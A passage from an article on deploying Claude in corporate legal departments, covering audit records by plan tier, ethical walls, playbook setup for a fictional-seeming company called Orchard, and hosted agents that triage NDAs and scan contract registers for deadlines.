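The records a department can get of Claude's work now depend on its plan. According to Anthropic's help page, the Compliance API reports Cowork sessions, logins, administrators' actions and changes to settings. A small department on the Team plan gets none of these records and would have to rely on activity records in its own monitoring software, which take technical work to set up. The departments most attracted by the plugin's low price are therefore the least likely to have a full record of what Claude did.

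Legal departments also need more than a list of who can open which folder. Lawyers often need an ethical wall, a barrier that keeps people working on one matter away from the files of another. At Orchard, the lawyer handling Aoife Byrne's grievance shouldn't share those files with colleagues who answer her routine data requests. Anthropic says the sharing settings for its October artifacts support ethical walls, and OpenAI is working with the law firm Latham & Watkins on rules for them. The February plugin has no ethical walls, so Orchard has to set the limits in its folders and connected systems.

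Anthropic has made setup easier, but it can't write a company's policy. During the interview in the May suite, Orchard has to give its positions on liability and data protection, and its lawyers still have to agree on them. The hidden cost that Ferrari described has shrunk most for teams that already have a written playbook. A team without one faces much of the same work with any product, unless it accepts a vendor's ready-made positions.

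McCarron's objection has held up best. According to Anthropic's deployment guide, hosted agents can now triage large numbers of NDAs, with limited permissions and a record of their actions, so Claude is no longer only a tool for one person at a desk. The May suite can also scan a company's contract register for cancellation deadlines. But someone has to keep that register complete, because Claude can't warn anyone about the renewal of a contract that purchasing signed and never filed. Contract management software reduces that risk when a company runs approval and signature through it, because it then records the contract before anyone signs.
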